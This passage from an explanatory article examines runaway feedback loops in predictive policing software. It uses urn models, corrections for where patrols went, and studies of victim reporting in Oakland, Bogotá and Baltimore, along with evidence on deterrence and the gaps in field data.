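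That answers the objection for drug crime, but it doesn't show that the same thing happens with burglary. Police learn of most burglaries from victims, regardless of where officers patrol. Burglary records could still be wrong for a different reason, which the Oakland study did not test.

The estimate of drug use also has a weakness, because it assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live. Lum defends this by arguing that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. A police chief could accept the estimate and still argue that street dealing, which neighbours complain about, was concentrated where officers had made the arrests. The survey can't show whether that is true. The feedback result doesn't depend on the answer, though, because extra finds would distort even records that were accurate to begin with.

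### Two areas and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with a simple probability model. A police department has one patrol and two areas. An urn holds balls in two colours, one for each area, and each day goes as follows:

1. The department draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the patrol to that ball's area.
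2. The patrol finds an incident with a probability equal to the area's crime rate.
3. If it finds one, the department adds another ball for that area. If not, the urn stays as it was.

An area's share of the balls is therefore both the department's estimate of the area's share of crime and the chance that the area gets the next patrol. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, so an area with 60% of the crime should get 60% of the patrols.

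Suppose a patrol finds an incident 15% of the time in area A and 10% of the time in area B, and the urn starts with 10 balls for each. Area A has 60% of the crime. Its pile of balls gains in two ways, because it gets a new ball more often per visit and because each new ball brings more visits. In proportion to its size, A's pile grows one and a half times as fast as B's. On the average path, this gives:

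B = 10 × (A / 10)^(2/3)

| Balls for A | Balls for B | A's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 46 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 215 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% |

Area A's share of patrols passes the correct 60% early on and keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that it tends to 100%, however small the difference in crime rates is. If the rates were 11% and 10%, the area with 11% would still end up with all the patrols.

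When crime rates are equal, the shares settle at a random level that depends on the starting balls and on early luck. With 10 balls each, A's long-run share would usually end up between 30% and 70%, and it would have no tendency to return to 50%.

The drift is slow in this example. A reaches 1,000 balls after about 8,650 patrols, which is nearly 24 years at one patrol a day. A department with many patrols would get there much sooner.

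It is also debatable whether sending every patrol to A is a mistake. A department that only wanted to find as many incidents as possible would do that, since a visit to A succeeds more often. But that department would also be wrong to read its records as a map of crime. When A had 82% of the balls, that reading would put B's share of crime at 18%, when it was 40%.

### Allowing for where the patrols went

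Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that changes only which finds enter the data. After each find, the department draws a second ball from the urn and records the find only if that ball belongs to the other area. The probability that a find is recorded therefore equals the other area's share of patrols. The table shows how this works when A gets 82% of patrols.

| Per 1,000 patrols | Area A | Area B |
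|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 820 | 180 |
| Finds | 123 | 18 |
| Chance that a find is recorded | 18% | 82% |
| Recorded finds | 22 | 15 |

Without the correction, 87% of the new balls would go to A. With it, A and B gain balls in the ratio 0.82 × 0.15 × 0.18 to 0.18 × 0.10 × 0.82. Both products contain 0.82 and 0.18, which cancel, leaving 0.15 to 0.10, or 60 to 40. The same cancellation works for any split of patrols, so the urn moves towards 60 to 40 from any starting mix.

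In this example, the department discards about three-quarters of its finds. It could instead keep them all and weight each by the inverse of the area's share of patrols, much as Coston and colleagues weighted closed hotline calls. Ensign and colleagues note that discarding and weighting use the same idea.

They also both fail if B gets no patrols, because there are then no finds in B to weight and every find in A is discarded. The urn model avoids this by choosing areas at random, but PredPol gave its customers a list of the highest-rated boxes. A department that patrolled only those boxes would lack overlap for the rest of the city.

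The correction also recovers only the rate at which officers *find* crime. Suppose A and B have equal amounts of drug dealing, but dealers work on the street in A and indoors in B. Officers might then find incidents on 15% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B, and the corrected urn would settle at 60 to 40 instead of 50 to 50. Ensign and colleagues accept that their remedies may fail when the records don't track the true crime rate.

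They tested the urn with the Oakland data. They paired the area with the most recorded incidents, which started with 609 balls, first with the second-highest area, which started with 379, and then with a randomly chosen area, which started with 7. Based on estimated drug use, the top area should have received 56.7% of patrols in the first pairing and 61.0% in the second. Without the correction, it ended up with all the patrols in both pairings, while the corrected urn settled near the right shares.

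They also simulated a year of PredPol's algorithm 300 times. The uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct shares. The corrected predictions fluctuated around those shares but were still noisy, which is a reason to doubt any single year's predictions.

### Adding crimes that victims report

Victims' reports reach the police from both areas every day, wherever the patrol is. Let w be the weight that the department gives to discovered crime and 1 − w the weight it gives to reported crime, and assume for now that reports match the true rates. The long-run share of patrols for area A, x, then satisfies:

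x = [w × 0.15x + (1 − w) × 0.15] / [w × (0.15x + 0.10(1 − x)) + (1 − w) × 0.25]

The top line is what A adds to the records on an average day, and the bottom line is what both areas add.

| Weight on discovered crime | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 0% | 60% |

Reported crime therefore weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it. Ensign and colleagues found the same in their Oakland simulations with equal weights. Their correction still works if the department applies it only to incidents that patrols discover and counts reports from the unpatrolled area in full.

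The loop's effect depends on the share of records that come from patrols. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures showing that victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene about 6%. At roughly that ratio, 7% of the records in the example would be discovered crime, and A would settle at about 61%. This supports PredPol's makers on burglary, but not on drug possession, where nearly all the records come from officers.

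The table also assumes that victims in both areas are equally likely to call the police. Suppose instead that all victims in B call but only half of those in A do. A department that used reports alone would then send 43% of its patrols to A, which has 60% of the crime. If it gave reports and discovered crime equal weight, A would get 50%. In this example the feedback loop raises A's share of patrols and the missing reports lower it, so a department that removed discovered crime from its data to break the loop would move A's share further from 60%.

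### Victim reports in Bogotá

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested the claim that victims' reports are a safe basis for prediction. They used a survey by Bogotá's chamber of commerce, which asks roughly 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. The survey covers all 19 urban districts, a level of local detail that is rare. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across districts.

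The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched each district's population and victimisation rate. They deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched the reporting rate found in the survey. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of these data. On each of 189 days, the model chose the 50 one-kilometre-wide squares with the highest predicted crime. The researchers repeated the whole process 50 times.

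When the model learned from all crimes, including unreported ones, it chose about the right number of squares in each district. When it learned only from reported crimes, it made large errors. It gave Usaquén, which had the city's highest victimisation rate and lowest reporting rate, only 20% of the hotspots it should have had. It gave Kennedy, where more victims reported crimes, 126%.

The researchers also measured how much true crime a square needed before the model would choose it.

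| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who told the police | Crimes a day needed for a hotspot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |

With complete data, the threshold was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hotspots. With only reported crimes, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to get the same attention. A much simpler model, a weighted average of each square's recent crimes, made similar errors, so the errors come mainly from the data.

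These errors did not consistently favour richer districts. The model under-predicted crime in Usaquén, one of the wealthiest parts of Bogotá, and predicted too many hotspots in Kennedy, a working-class and lower-class district. The study therefore shows that unequal reporting misdirects patrols, but not whom this harms in general. In another city, that would depend on who calls the police.

To correct for differences in reporting, Akpinar and colleagues divided each prediction by the district's exact reporting rate, which a real department would not have. Most districts then got about the right number of hotspots, but often in the wrong squares, because the correction also magnifies chance differences between squares. Suppose two squares in Usaquén each have eight crimes, and victims there report 13% of crimes. By chance, one square may have one report and the other none. Dividing by 0.13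 turns these into 7.7 crimes and zero.

To save computing time, the researchers simulated only one in 40 of the city's crimes, which makes such accidents more common. But their squares were about 43 times the area of a PredPol box, so a real box would contain about as few crimes as a simulated square. The problem is therefore probably realistic for software that predicts crime in very small areas.

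*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's crime records with those of similar areas and flags areas whose records stand out. The paper presents this as a way to audit the records and warns that a flag is not an estimate of missing crime. If victims in all the similar areas did not report crimes, none of those areas would stand out.

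### Baltimore, where the bias did not always grow

A department that gives up predictive software will probably go back to maps of recent crime, which rely on the same records. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares the two options using Baltimore's crime records. It simulates 300 days starting in January 2019 with PredPol's algorithm and with two density maps, one built from the past month's crimes and the other from at least a year's.

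They varied three things: the number of officers (40 or 400), the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assault), and whether the data included reported crime or only what officers detected. They ran each of the eight resulting settings 20 times. After each day, the crimes the simulated officers detected went into the data for the next day's patrols.

PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by share of police, and in six by police relative to crime. However, its gaps grew over time in more settings than the maps' gaps did.

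| Settings, out of 8, in which the gap grew | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Black and white neighbourhoods, share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Black and white neighbourhoods, police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

In the settings where the racial gap shrank, patrols had started out favouring one group's neighbourhoods and were shifting towards the other's. Semsar and colleagues warn that in a longer run the gap might have closed and then reopened in the opposite direction. They also note that the crime records changed during the year, perhaps with the seasons, and that such changes can interrupt a feedback loop. The urn model leaves out these interruptions because its crime rates are fixed.

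The direction of the drift depended on which crimes PredPol's algorithm used. When it used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used all crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings, and most of the neighbourhoods that received a larger share of police than of crime were white, such as Mount Vernon and Canton.

The finding is a reason not to assume that Oakland's pattern holds everywhere. It is weaker evidence about real over-policing in Baltimore, because Semsar and colleagues treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes. They also assumed that victims report 40% of crimes in every neighbourhood, which rules out the differences in reporting found in Bogotá. If residents of some Black neighbourhoods rarely call the police, crime there would be higher than the records show, and patrols that looked excessive might not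 be.

Semsar and colleagues also discuss a 2022 simulation in which Chapman and colleagues ran PredPol's algorithm on randomly scattered crimes. Hotspots formed within 48 days when what patrols found was added to the data, but not when it was left out. Chapman and colleagues attributed the hotspots to the model. Semsar and colleagues reply that police could patrol only ten areas, so some areas had to receive all the attention even if the model rated every area equally.

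### Scores that choose their next labels

The same loop can arise wherever an agency uses a score to decide which cases to investigate. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proves that retraining the model only on those cases can produce the worst model available, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to its scores.

The proof uses an invented example that can easily be restated in terms of lending. Nine in ten applicants are of type 1 and the rest are of type 2, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has one setting, which treats both types alike at zero and favours type 2 above zero. With complete data, zero is the best setting. But if the lender starts even slightly above zero, it lends only to type 2 and sees only their repayments. The maximum setting fits those records best, so retraining moves the model there, and the lender never learns that type 1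 would have repaid.

The paper proposes training on the worst case for rejected applicants, within limits on how likely each one is to repay. The lender can narrow those limits by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. In a simulated lending market with 400 rounds of retraining, this method came closest to the model that a lender with complete data would have reached. A doubly robust estimate was badly wrong, probably because a strict cut-off leaves no accepted applicants below it, so there is no overlap.

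The lender still has to know how similar the chances of repaying are among similar applicants, and according to the paper, accepted cases can't show this when the cut-off is strict. In one experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. Police could do the equivalent by sending a few patrols to randomly chosen boxes. The researchers tested the method only on lending, where the outcome is clear once a loan has been made. The result is less certain when a patrol finds nothing, because a crime may have happened out of sight.

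### What field studies have not confirmed

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) runs simulations of this kind under many combinations of assumptions, including for predictive policing. According to the paper, the aim is to learn which assumptions matter most, and the results do not forecast what will happen in a particular place. For patrols, most of the important assumptions concern how officers, victims and offenders behave, and there is little field evidence on these.

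All the feedback simulations assume that patrols find a lot of crime just by being present. In the urn example, a patrol finds something on 10% to 15% of visits. In the Baltimore study, one officer detects half of all the crimes in a neighbourhood, and three officers detect 87.5%. But in a Pittsburgh field trial summarised by Akpinar and colleagues, 20,000 patrols of predicted hotspots led to four arrests. Officers may record many incidents without making an arrest, but even if they recorded a hundred for each arrest, they would have found something on only 2% of patrols. These patrols targeted serious violence, and officers looking for drugs would probably find more.

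The Los Angeles trial doesn't settle the matter, because Brantingham and colleagues found both more arrests and more recorded crime in the algorithm's boxes.

The simulations also leave out deterrence, which is the main reason police patrol hotspots. The evidence for deterrence is mixed. The Pittsburgh trial reported that serious violent crime fell 34% in temporary hotspots and 24% in chronic ones, while a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in crime.

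If patrols deter crime, the feedback can work in the opposite direction. Suppose two areas each have 100 violent crimes a month, victims report them all, and patrols prevent 24 a month in whichever area they cover. After a month of patrols in the first area, police have recorded 76 crimes there and 100 in the second, so the software moves the patrols to the second area. A month later it moves them back. Neither area keeps the patrols permanently, but each loses them while they are preventing crime. This example may fit a department that relies on reported burglaries or robberies better than the urn model does, but the urn model is probably closer for one that relies on drug arrests.

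The simulations of Oakland, Bogotá and Baltimore also hold victims' willingness to call the police fixed, whatever the police do. Isaac cites a study of large US cities that linked a 10% larger police force to a 1.54% higher rate of reporting for household thefts. Isaac also cites an estimate that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. Heavy patrols could therefore raise or lower the number of reports from an area, depending on how officers behave there.

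Some newer models include these effects. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) simulates policies in Bolivia. In its model, people report more crime when they trust institutions, and patrols push some crime into unpatrolled areas. The model counts simulated crime and simulated reports separately, so reports can rise without a rise in crime. But the Pittsburgh trial found no sign that crime had moved nearby, so field evidence doesn't settle whether a model should include displacement.

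A feedback loop can form only if officers patrol where the software sends them and the department feeds what they find back into the software. Police in Plainfield ignored nearly all the boxes the software flagged, so it could have learned almost nothing from directed patrols. No field study has followed a department's predictions, patrols and finds through repeated updates to see whether the predictions drift. Measuring drift would also require sending some patrols to randomly chosen boxes.
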